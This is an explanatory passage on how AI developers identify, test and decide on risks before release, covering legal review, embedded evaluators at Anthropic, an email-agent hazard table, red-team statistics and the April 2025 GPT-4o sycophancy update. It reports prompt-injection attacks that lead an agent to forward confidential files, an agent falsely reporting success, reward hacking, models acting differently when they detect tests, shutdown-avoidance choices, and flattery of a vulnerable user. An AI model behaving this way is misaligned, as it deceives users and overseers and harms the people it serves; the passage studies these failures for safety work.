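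Valukas found that GM's engineers had known for about a decade that the cars could stall, but had classed this as a customer convenience issue. They did not realise that the same fault disabled the airbags. GM's in-house lawyers were handling lawsuits over crashes in which airbags had failed, and from 2010 outside lawyers warned them that a jury might award punitive damages. In 2011 the in-house lawyers pressed the engineers to investigate, but the investigation dragged on for more than two years, and none of the lawyers took the problem to Michael Millikin, the general counsel. Only settlements above $5 million needed his approval, so smaller ones could go through without his knowledge. He said he first learned of the defect in February 2014.

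These lawyers were close enough to the problem to see it, which suggests that embedding them in development teams would not have helped by itself. GM's reporting rule was based on the cost of a case rather than the danger to the public. An AI developer could require embedded lawyers to tell the general counsel about any second similar injury, even if both claims are small.

Valukas also reported that a GM training presentation suggested that staff writing about safety use "issue" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". Some employees told his team that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the lawyers did not want any. Such a belief can leave a company's records incomplete even if no lawyer told staff not to take notes.

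Critics pointed out that Valukas's law firm had worked for GM before, and some thought he had been too lenient with senior executives. That is a reason to be careful with his conclusions about what the executives knew, but it matters less for his criticism of the legal department. GM dismissed 15 employees after the investigation, including several lawyers.

### Whether legal review makes records less candid

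Lawyers, or employees' ideas about what lawyers want, can make records less candid, but how often this happens is unclear. Neither the breach interviews nor the GM investigation compared companies that had legal review with similar companies that did not, and engineers may not write frankly about their own mistakes even when no lawyer is involved.

The usual reply is that confidential advice encourages frank questions. An engineer who is unsure whether a test result has crossed one of the company's capability thresholds will ask a lawyer more readily if the question is unlikely to turn up in court. The Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning in *Upjohn*, and a lawyer in the cybersecurity study called the lack of privilege "a disincentive and also a concern for candor". In the Capital One story, lawyers discouraged written reports because they thought privilege had become less reliable,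 which gives this argument some support. But a frank conversation with a lawyer does little for safety if the engineers who have to fix the problem never get a clear account of it.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting documents about the response to a breach whether or not a lawyer was involved, while requiring companies to disclose specific technical evidence. An AI developer can get part of the benefit without a new law by keeping two documents. Safety staff would write the test report and have the final say over its wording, assuming that a court may one day read it. Lawyers would put their legal analysis in a separate, privileged memo. They could still suggest changes to the test report, some of which would improve it, such as removing a claim that the tests do not support. The company would save every version so that anyone could later see what the lawyers had asked for. It would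 have to accept that plaintiffs would probably get some useful evidence this way.

Outsiders can rarely compare a developer's internal and published writing, but METR read both the private and public versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was slightly under two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, so its public statement was defensible. METR nevertheless concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. There is no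 public evidence that lawyers were responsible for the difference.

### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had placed six METR employees inside the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have company laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. In principle, the evaluators can gain the informal knowledge that embedded specialists have without becoming employees of the company they judge.

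METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can insist on removing information in a few narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed. These terms are less restrictive than what the industry had wanted earlier. According to a Reuters report from the same week, cited by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. None of the reported terms lets METR stop a release.

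Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators, and in October only METR was in the top one. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, was in the lowest tier and was reviewing one chapter of the August risk report. Evaluators in that tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. At the end of November, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described METR, SecureBio and Accenture as all having "employee-like access". Either Anthropic had widened access since October, or the article did not distinguish between the tiers.

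Anthropic says its evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR comes close to this standard. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies let it access and use their models for free. The six METR evaluators work separately from the rest of the organization, so that even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work.

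Accenture is less clearly independent. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together, which gives Accenture an obvious reason not to embarrass Anthropic. Some critics compare the whole arrangement to accounting, where companies also choose their own auditors, and say that only government regulation would solve the problem.

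METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

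The November findings came from a separate 11-week project, not from the embedded team. METR interviewed roughly 15 employees for that project. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may be true, but the redactions mean the public has to take METR's word for much of its assessment. The embedded team could face the same problem, depending on how narrowly Anthropic reads its redaction categories.

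Legal privilege could become the biggest gap in the arrangement. NDTV reports that METR cannot see legally privileged information, customer data or details of how Anthropic's models are built. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the same categories as grounds for redaction, which would be a milder restriction. If METR cannot see privileged material at all, a company could withhold an awkward incident report by having a lawyer commission it, as companies do after data breaches. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this. It could rule out the practice by promising always to give METR test results and the facts of an incident, whoever requested them.

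Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects METR's six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and would like the team to grow as the models become more capable. Rotating the evaluators would also help keep them independent, since someone who has shared an office with Anthropic's staff for two years may find it as hard to criticise them as an embedded lawyer would.

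Sam Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, but by mid-October the company had not presented a plan. Its November agreements with METR and three other organisations exclude the company's Slack and appear to give less access than Anthropic's commitment. METR now has a role at both companies, so an error in its methods could affect what the public knows about each. In his essay of 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed regulation that could include evaluators with employee-like access, along with mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. For now, both developers choose their own evaluators and can decline to renew their agreements.

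## Listing the risks and testing for them

Reviewers mostly test for risks already on a list, however much access they have. A developer's list usually starts with a few broad categories in its safety framework. Staff then work out specific ways each kind of harm could happen and write tests for them. A risk can drop out at any point in this process, often because nobody knows how to measure it.

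### Where the list comes from

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up its own development. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either too sudden or too permanent to fix afterwards. The measurability requirement stops staff from making promises they cannot test, but it also excludes severe harms that nobody has a good test for. OpenAI puts several of these, such as a model hiding its abilities or copying itself without permission, in a separate group for further research. In the same version, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, which had been on the list since 2023.

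Other organisations list quite different risks. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) covers five areas: crime and misuse, false information, critical systems, effects on society and thinking, and catastrophe. The social effects include slow changes to employment and education. A pre-release test can hardly detect harm that builds up over ten years, so it is reasonable to leave such effects out of release review, as long as someone else monitors them.

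A more worrying omission is the setting where a model works. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and tends to do, and pay less systematic attention to its tools, permissions and surroundings. For example, a model that could otherwise only write text can delete a customer database if it has the right password.

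A category such as cybersecurity is too broad to test directly, so staff write threat models, which describe who would cause the harm, which steps they would take, and which steps the AI would make easier. For example, criminals who want to hold a hospital's computers to ransom must get into the network, spread through it, encrypt the files and collect the money. If most gangs fail at spreading through the network, testers should measure how much the AI helps with that. They would learn little from testing how well it writes fraudulent emails, since the gangs can already write those. The main weakness of threat models is that experts may disagree about which step is hardest.

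Developers can also identify risks from past incidents and add a test after each one, as OpenAI did for flattery after an April 2025 update made ChatGPT too flattering. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database cover many companies, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that these collections depend largely on voluntary reports and so favour events that attracted attention over those that were most likely or most severe. Published catalogues of AI risks can include risks a team has missed, though a long catalogue may seem complete when it isn't.

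Red teamers sometimes find a risk that nobody had listed, if their instructions leave them time to explore. A team hired to spend 40 hours trying to extract bomb recipes from a model will probably report only on that risk.

### A hazard analysis for an email agent

Engineers in older industries have more systematic ways to look for hazards. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a design and asks how that part could deviate from its intended behaviour, why, and with what result. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team breaks the system into elements and asks how each could fail. In both methods, the team also records existing and planned safeguards.

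Suppose a developer wants to release an agent that can read a user's email and can send, forward and delete messages. The team wants to prevent leaks of private information, loss of money and loss of important messages. Going through the agent's powers one by one might produce a table like this:

| Unsafe action | Possible cause | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards a confidential contract to a stranger | An incoming message contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user | The user must approve forwarding to any new address |
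| Deletes messages that the user needs | The user asked it to "tidy up" the inbox, and it misread what that meant | Deleted messages stay recoverable for 30 days |
| Sends hundreds of replies | It answers another automatic system, which answers back | A limit of 20 messages an hour |
| Reports that it sent an urgent message when it did not | The mail server rejected the message, and the agent did not check | The software reports success only after the server confirms it |

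The team then asks how each safeguard could fail. An attacker could get round the approval rule for forwarding by first sending the user a harmless question. Once the user has replied, the attacker's address is no longer new, and the agent can forward the contract without asking. The team could close this gap by requiring approval for every attachment, but a user who sees 50 requests a day will soon click "yes" without reading them. The team could instead require approval only for confidential documents, but it would then rely on software to recognise them. Each option leaves some risk, and the team should record which risk it accepted and why.

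Testers can also use the table to decide what to try. They can send the agent 500 emails with hidden instructions and count how often it obeys, or reject an outgoing message and see what the agent reports.

These methods work best on systems with clear boundaries and predictable parts. Ziosi and colleagues point out that they are harder to apply to frontier AI because it is complex and general-purpose. Four rows cover much of what can go wrong when an agent has three powers over an inbox, but the number of combinations grows quickly if the agent also gets a web browser and a company credit card. Analyzing one agent would also tend to miss problems that appear only when a million users' agents start writing to one another.

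### Events with no precedent

Mature industries can check their lists of risks against decades of accident reports. Frontier AI has few such records, and they may be a poor guide to future accidents. Ziosi and colleagues therefore describe systematically identifying events that have never happened as an open problem for developers. They treat the problem as a mismatch with traditional risk management, not a failure by companies to apply known methods. They deliberately offer no solution, but suggest that safety teams, researchers, regulators and the people who run incident databases should work on one.

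One existing technique is scenario writing, in which analysts extend current trends into the near future and write credible stories about the more distant future. Scenarios are particularly uncertain for AI because developers assess a model early, while much of the harm may appear only after other companies have built the model into their products.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to organise this work that borrows from an American terrorism insurance programme. The programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. The scenario gave the street corner, the weight of explosive, the amount of radioactive material and the wind direction. These details let insurers estimate the damage even though no such attack had happened.

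Carpenter and colleagues propose that an agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, write a detailed story of an AI catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for a living, would estimate how likely the event was and how much it would cost, and update their estimates from real events. The agency would combine these figures into an overall estimate of risk, publish it with the story, and start on the next one. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to stay independent, which should make it harder for a writer who likes a story to inflate its probability. They also want each story to show which human or machine action would have prevented the disaster, to help people choose safeguards.

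They divide possible catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that no one has observed or imagined. Each story about a new kind of catastrophe moves it from the third group to the second. In their mathematical model, an analyst who relies on history will underestimate the expected loss. If an imagined disaster strikes at a yearly rate λ with average loss ξ, and the analyst had probability π of considering it without the story, the shortfall is (1 − π)λξ. For a $10 billion disaster that happens on average once in 50 years, the shortfall is $150 million a year if the analyst had a 25% chance of considering it.

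This result depends heavily on the assumption that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. Nobody can check that assumption for disasters that have not happened, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise lacks a reality check. They also warn that a team that has written a hundred stories may become overconfident and think little remains to be imagined. The exercise may not give release reviewers a reliable estimate of total risk, but a detailed story gives testers something specific to try.

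### What a clean test proves

When testers find no failures at all, they can still calculate how high the failure rate might be. Assume that a model fails in each conversation with the same unknown probability p, and that the conversations are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect another. The probability of n conversations without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

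(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3, and therefore:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the formal version to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The 95% describes the method's reliability, meaning that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such test runs would show no failures. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test cannot show that.

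| Clean independent trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.58% | about 58,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001%, or 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The last column is the failure rate multiplied by the number of conversations, which *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends as a first approximation. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. A narrow definition might include only harmful answers, while a broader one would add gibberish and any answer the model should have refused to give.

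A developer needs about 30 million trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10 million. At one minute per conversation, a person would need about 250 years of full-time work to read them all. Developers therefore use another AI model as a grader, but graders also make mistakes. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n), and the developer needs 37.5 million trials.

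One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The developer will probably fix the fault, but the fix makes a slightly different model, so strictly speaking the count of trials starts again from zero. Rerunning only the conversation that failed would show whether the fix works there, but not whether it caused new failures elsewhere.

Small tests are still useful for common harms, but much less so for rare ones. Kaur considers a model that misbehaves in either 1% or 0.5% of trials. If both rates seemed equally likely beforehand, 520 trials without misbehavior cut the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result cuts the probability of the higher rate only to about 44%.

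Better attacks can help more than extra trials. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a skilled attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model but only 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed attack is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark for a harm that occurs in 0.1% of trials. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models doesn't help testers distinguish between them, even if its success rate is high.

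A developer with two safeguards can multiply their failure rates only if the safeguards fail independently, and one cleverly worded request might defeat both. Suppose the model's own refusals and a separate filter each pass 10,000 trials without a failure, which puts the upper bound on each failure rate at about 0.0003. With independence, the bound on both failing together would be about 0.0003 × 0.0003, or 1 in 11 million. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 2020 result that, without assuming independence, the separate tests give no stronger a bound than the same total number of tests of the whole system. For 20,000 trials, that bound is 0.00015, or 1,500 failures a day at 10 million requests a day.

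Developers' published results often omit information needed to apply the rule. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each, so neither number can be used directly as n in the formula. Some developers reported 0% without giving the number of trials. If a company rounds to the nearest whole per cent, it would also report 49 failures in 10,000 trials as 0%. These selected results do not show how common such gaps are.

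### When use differs from the tests

The rule of three applies only to conversations like the ones in the test. Suppose all 10,000 clean trials were short conversations in English, but 2% of real conversations are long ones, in which the model fails 5% of the time. With 10 million conversations a day, 200,000 would be long, and the model would fail in 10,000 of those. That is more than three times the upper limit of 3,000 that the rule seemed to give, and another million short English trials would not reveal the problem.

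Attackers make the difference larger because they search for failures and reuse whatever works. If the email agent obeyed none of the 500 messages with hidden instructions, the upper bound is 0.6%. An attacker who sent 1,000 similar messages might therefore still succeed about six times. An attacker who invents a new kind of message could succeed more often, and the test gives no upper bound on that success rate.

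If testers know how their sample differs from real use, they can correct for the difference by weighting the results. For example, if medical questions make up 20% of real use but only 10% of the tests, each failure on a medical question should count double. Weighting fails when the tests leave out some kind of conversation, since there are no results to weight.

OpenAI has tried to bring its tests closer to real use by replaying old conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next answer. An AI grader counted several kinds of misbehaviour in the answers, and after release the team compared its forecasts with what happened. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from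 four releases in the GPT-5 series.

The forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replays predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the replays were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests. Those tests use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. But for GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's.

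The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of earning rewards in training without doing the task as intended. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, such as how the model's tools behaved, rather than to changes in what users asked. Better engineering might therefore fix many of them. The main study left out business customers, uploaded files and OpenAI's coding agent, so it provides less evidence about agents that act on a user's behalf.

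### Estimating failures of a new kind

Testers may also want to know how likely the next session is to reveal a kind of failure they have never seen. Ecologists have a similar problem in estimating the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, that estimates this chance by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of animals caught. If testers run 1,000 sessions and see 30 kinds of failure exactly once each, the next session has about a 3% chance of producing a new kind.

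Testers who check the estimated chance of a new kind of failure every day, and stop as soon as it looks low enough, will sometimes stop because of luck. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often testers check it. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the chance had fallen below 10%. Using an imperfect AI grader and checking only some of its verdicts cut the number of accurate labels needed to 896, but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

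The chance of finding a "new" failure depends on how finely testers divide the failures. Li and colleagues used 538 categories for at most 1,033 failed sessions, which left many failures nearly unique. Broader categories would have lowered that chance sooner without making the agent safer. A developer using this method should therefore set its categories, or the rule for creating them, before seeing the results.

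The method also gives a typing error the same weight as a catastrophe. Li and colleagues say that no method based on sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm from unseen failures if a very unlikely one could do unlimited harm. A failure that occurs once in 10 billion conversations would happen about every three years in a service that handles 10 million a day. If it caused $5 billion of damage, the damage would average 50 cents per conversation, but testers would need about 30 billion clean trials to rule it out.

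### Forecasting rare behaviour

The rule of three uses only whether each trial failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, also uses how close each trial came to failing. A model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and answer it on the thousandth attempt. The researchers measured the probability that the model would answer each request, and looked at how the highest probability grew as they added more requests.

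The researchers found that if p is the highest success probability among n requests, −log p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests works once in a million attempts and the worst of 1,000 works once in 10,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen from six to four, or by a third. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 requests should work about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. The researchers fitted this pattern to the ten highest values in a small test set and extended it to much larger numbers of requests.

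To check the forecasts, the researchers had a version of Claude trained without the usual refusals write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 of these requests and compared it with results from up to 90,000 others. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

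The errors could be much larger, however. Across all the tests that forecast the single most dangerous request, 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. The largest errors mostly involved very small probabilities. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model. They made up 34% of the forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

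For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less work than generating thousands of answers and checking them. In a smaller experiment with complete answers, they predicted whether the worst request would work more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases. They also forecast how often Claude would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions, but its choices there may not reflect how it acts in real work.

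The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many requests as the test set, far short of the billions that a popular model may receive. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the kinds of requests change, so their method has the same weakness as the rule of three. The method also requires testers to name the behaviour in advance.

### How long testers get

Reported testing periods are hard to compare because companies start counting at different points. Outsiders tested early versions of GPT-4o for several months, but the *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its own tests for catastrophic risks into one week. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch was stressful for staff.

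In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers had six months to test GPT-4 before its 2023 release, while some had less than a week for OpenAI's new o3 model. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. METR had about three weeks with early versions of o3, and about four weeks with GPT-5 that summer.

For the models of 2026, the dates of public announcements give only a rough idea of how much time testers had. OpenAI announced its plans for outside assessors of Astra in August, and assessors who started after that had less than a month before the company classified the model. At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it would delay its latest model by six weeks for security reasons, but testers may not get all of that time.

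Automation can shorten tests that consist of running many prompts, but it helps less when a person has to get to know a model and follow up odd results. One tester told the *Financial Times* that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities had become apparent only after two months. METR's review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took 11 weeks, even though it covered a single question about one company. Developers could make the figures more useful by publishing how many days each group of testers had, which version of the model they used, and whether they finished before the release decision.

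### Hidden abilities and recognisable tests

Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than its later users will have. Suppose a model breaks into a test computer in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably conclude that the model cannot do it, but a user who tries 30 times has a 79% chance of at least one success. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also alter the results. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, especially if the testers had little time to improve their methods.

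Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Artificial details can reveal the test, such as a fictional company that leaves its passwords in a file with an obvious name. Williams and colleagues found that models judged replayed conversations to be tests about as rarely as they did real use, and much less often than they did traditional tests. This is encouraging for testing ordinary chats, but realistic tests are harder to build for an agent that uses many tools, because testers have to imitate every website, file and program that it might inspect.

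A model's ability to recognize tests also makes its failure rate harder to estimate. Kaur notes that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it detects a test, combining more tests adds little evidence, because all the results depend on that strategy. The trials are then not independent, and even 30 million without a failure would not show that the failure rate in real use is below 1 in 10 million.

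## Weighing the evidence and deciding on release

Test results leave a range of possible failure rates no matter how many tests a developer runs, and someone has to decide whether the company can accept the highest rate in that range. At OpenAI the chief executive normally decides, and at Anthropic two executives have shared the decision. They read a file that other people wrote, not the thousands of transcripts, so a danger missing from the file will probably not affect the decision.

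### What goes into the file

The capability results should show whether the model has reached one of the company's thresholds, but they are often inconclusive. An executive who reads only "threshold not confirmed" would not know that someone still has to decide whether to apply stricter safeguards. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards despite the uncertainty.

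Next, the decision-maker should review the safeguard tests and check that the company tested the same safeguards it plans to ship. OpenAI's Safeguards Report includes how well each measure worked in tests and its notable limitations, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Test results may be out of date if the company has since changed its safeguards. OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests GPT-6.2 Astra refuses after finding that users could more easily talk the model out of its refusals, according to the company's system card, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Results can also be wrong. OpenAI (2026) corrected some of GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the test.

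The legal memo covers compliance and legal exposure, not whether the model is safe enough, but a busy executive can easily read "legal has no objection" as approval. The policy memo often contains few numbers, so it is easy to skim when it comes with 40 pages of test scores.

The file should record dissents in the dissenters' own words. If the launch team summarises them, "I think this model misleads users" can turn into "some concerns about tone". Some staff will object only anonymously, so the file should also allow unsigned dissents, although nobody can then question the dissenter.

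The statement of residual risk should cover what could still go wrong, how often, how badly and for whom. It should also name the assumption that the estimate depends on most. A rating of "low" is not much use, since one person might use it for 30 failures a day and another for 3,000. If staff cannot estimate the frequency, they should write that down.

The decision-maker can also attach conditions to a release. For example, OpenAI initially planned to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers while releasing the rest of the model much more widely.

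### Checklists, risk reports and safety cases

A release checklist has a box for each task, such as "red-teaming finished" or "privacy notice updated". Pilots and surgeons use checklists because people under pressure forget steps they know well. But a tick shows only that someone ran a test, not that the test was any good. The list also leaves out any danger that its writers didn't think of.

In a risk report, staff describe the dangers and safeguards and judge the overall level of risk. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required one every three to six months. Anthropic uses these reports to explain how its models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and its safeguards relate to each other, and where its measures fall short of what it recommends for the whole industry. A reader may not notice how much the overall judgement depends on one weak piece of evidence, such as the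 small staff survey that METR criticised in the February report. A report may also be several months old when the company has to decide whether to release a new model.

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "releasing this email agent to 5,000 people will not cause a serious leak". The writers break the claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. They might argue that the agent rarely obeys hidden instructions, that users must approve every attachment, and that engineers can switch off forwarding within minutes. A critic can challenge each step. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind may update a safety case after release if monitoring gives it a reason to.

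People who write safety cases usually know which conclusion their employer wants, and this can bias their work. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the main contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. An AI developer could reduce this bias by paying a separate team to write the best case against release and giving the decision-maker both cases.

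### A one-page decision record

The written decision should fit on a page, whatever form the evidence takes. The example below is for the hypothetical email agent, after testers sent it 500 emails with hidden instructions and it obeyed none of the instructions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release to 5,000 volunteers on 1 February 2027, and to nobody else yet |
| Decided by | The chief executive, after the review group voted six to two for release with conditions |
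| Reasons | No failures in 500 attacks; users must approve every attachment; deleted messages stay recoverable for 30 days |
| Residual risk accepted | The agent may still obey up to 0.6% of similar attacks. At one attack per user per month, that is up to 30 a month. Users may approve a leak without reading the request. We have no estimate for new kinds of attack. |
| Conditions | No web browser; at most 20 messages an hour; an engineer on call who can switch off forwarding within 15 minutes |
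| Stop if | An attacker obtains one private document, or users approve most requests within two seconds |
| Dissent | Head of red team: "The same three people wrote all 500 emails. I would wait two weeks for an outside team." |
| Answer to the dissent | The outside team starts today, and we will not add users until it reports |
| Re-examine | 1 March 2027, or before the agent gets any new tool. Access ends on that date unless the chief executive renews the decision. |

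The expiry date is there because people postpone reviews of products that seem to be working. If access ends by default, the product team has a reason to make sure the review happens. The company's lawyers may dislike the dissent, since a plaintiff could quote it after an accident. But if a written answer accompanies it, the company can at least show that someone considered the objection.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

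OpenAI's best-documented bad release decision concerned a routine update, which the company describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. Since launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Engineers usually tested many small changes separately and then combined them into one model.

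The April changes included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and new ways of handling memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In the review, automated tests covered mathematics, coding, general usefulness and personality. Experienced model designers also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. Frontier models got additional tests for severe risks. Finally, a small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

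The automated test results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for a while and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

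OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to act on the good numbers or on a few people's unease. It launched "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B result deserved less weight than it got. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then measured users' approval, so a flattering model was likely to do well. Suppose that one update in ten is bad, that 85% of bad updates and 90% of good ones pass the A/B test, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the bad ones and 15% of the good ones. If the two signals are independent, an update that passes the A/B test but makes the testers uneasy has about a 30% chance of being bad. These figures are invented, but they show how testers' vague unease can be more informative than a precise A/B test that measures the wrong thing. If the risk were 30%, a week's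 delay to find out what the testers meant would have been reasonable.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. They began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April and finished about 24 hours later. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

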